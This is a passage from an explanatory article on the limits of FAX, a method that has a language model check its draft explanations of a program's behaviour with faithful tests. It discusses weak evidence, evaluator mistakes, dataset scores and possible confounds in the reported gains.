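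Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. If removing the iron changes what the program does, the program may have prioritized iron, or it may have treated iron as a sign of something else nearby. The language model chooses which claims to check and how, so it can miss the test that would have exposed a false claim. The evaluator also makes mistakes. It may propose an impossible change to the game or rely on its own ideas about how people play.

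A high score doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. On three familiar datasets on diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. Guessing would score about 0.5 because there are only two possible outcomes, and a language model can also draw on background knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models, the language model without tools fell below FAX, which scored 0.71.

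Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs of inherently faithful tools "may be less informative than richer post-hoc explanations", because they usually answer a question about one changed input. FAX therefore lets the language model use SHAP and similar tools alongside the faithful ones when it drafts an explanation, but only the faithful ones when it checks the draft. A language model rated FAX's explanations for the game 0.90 out of 1 for informativeness, the same as those from the unchecked system. But it also gave 0.85 to explanations written without any tools, whose predictions were right only 14% of the time.

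Some of FAX's gain may come from making simpler claims. The evaluator bases its predictions on what each explanation claims, so an explanation limited to a few tested facts may be tested on easier questions than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues suggest also testing every explanation on the same fixed set of game states. They didn't give the unchecked system an equal number of extra program runs, so part of the improvement could come from the additional information those runs provide, whether or not they targeted particular claims.
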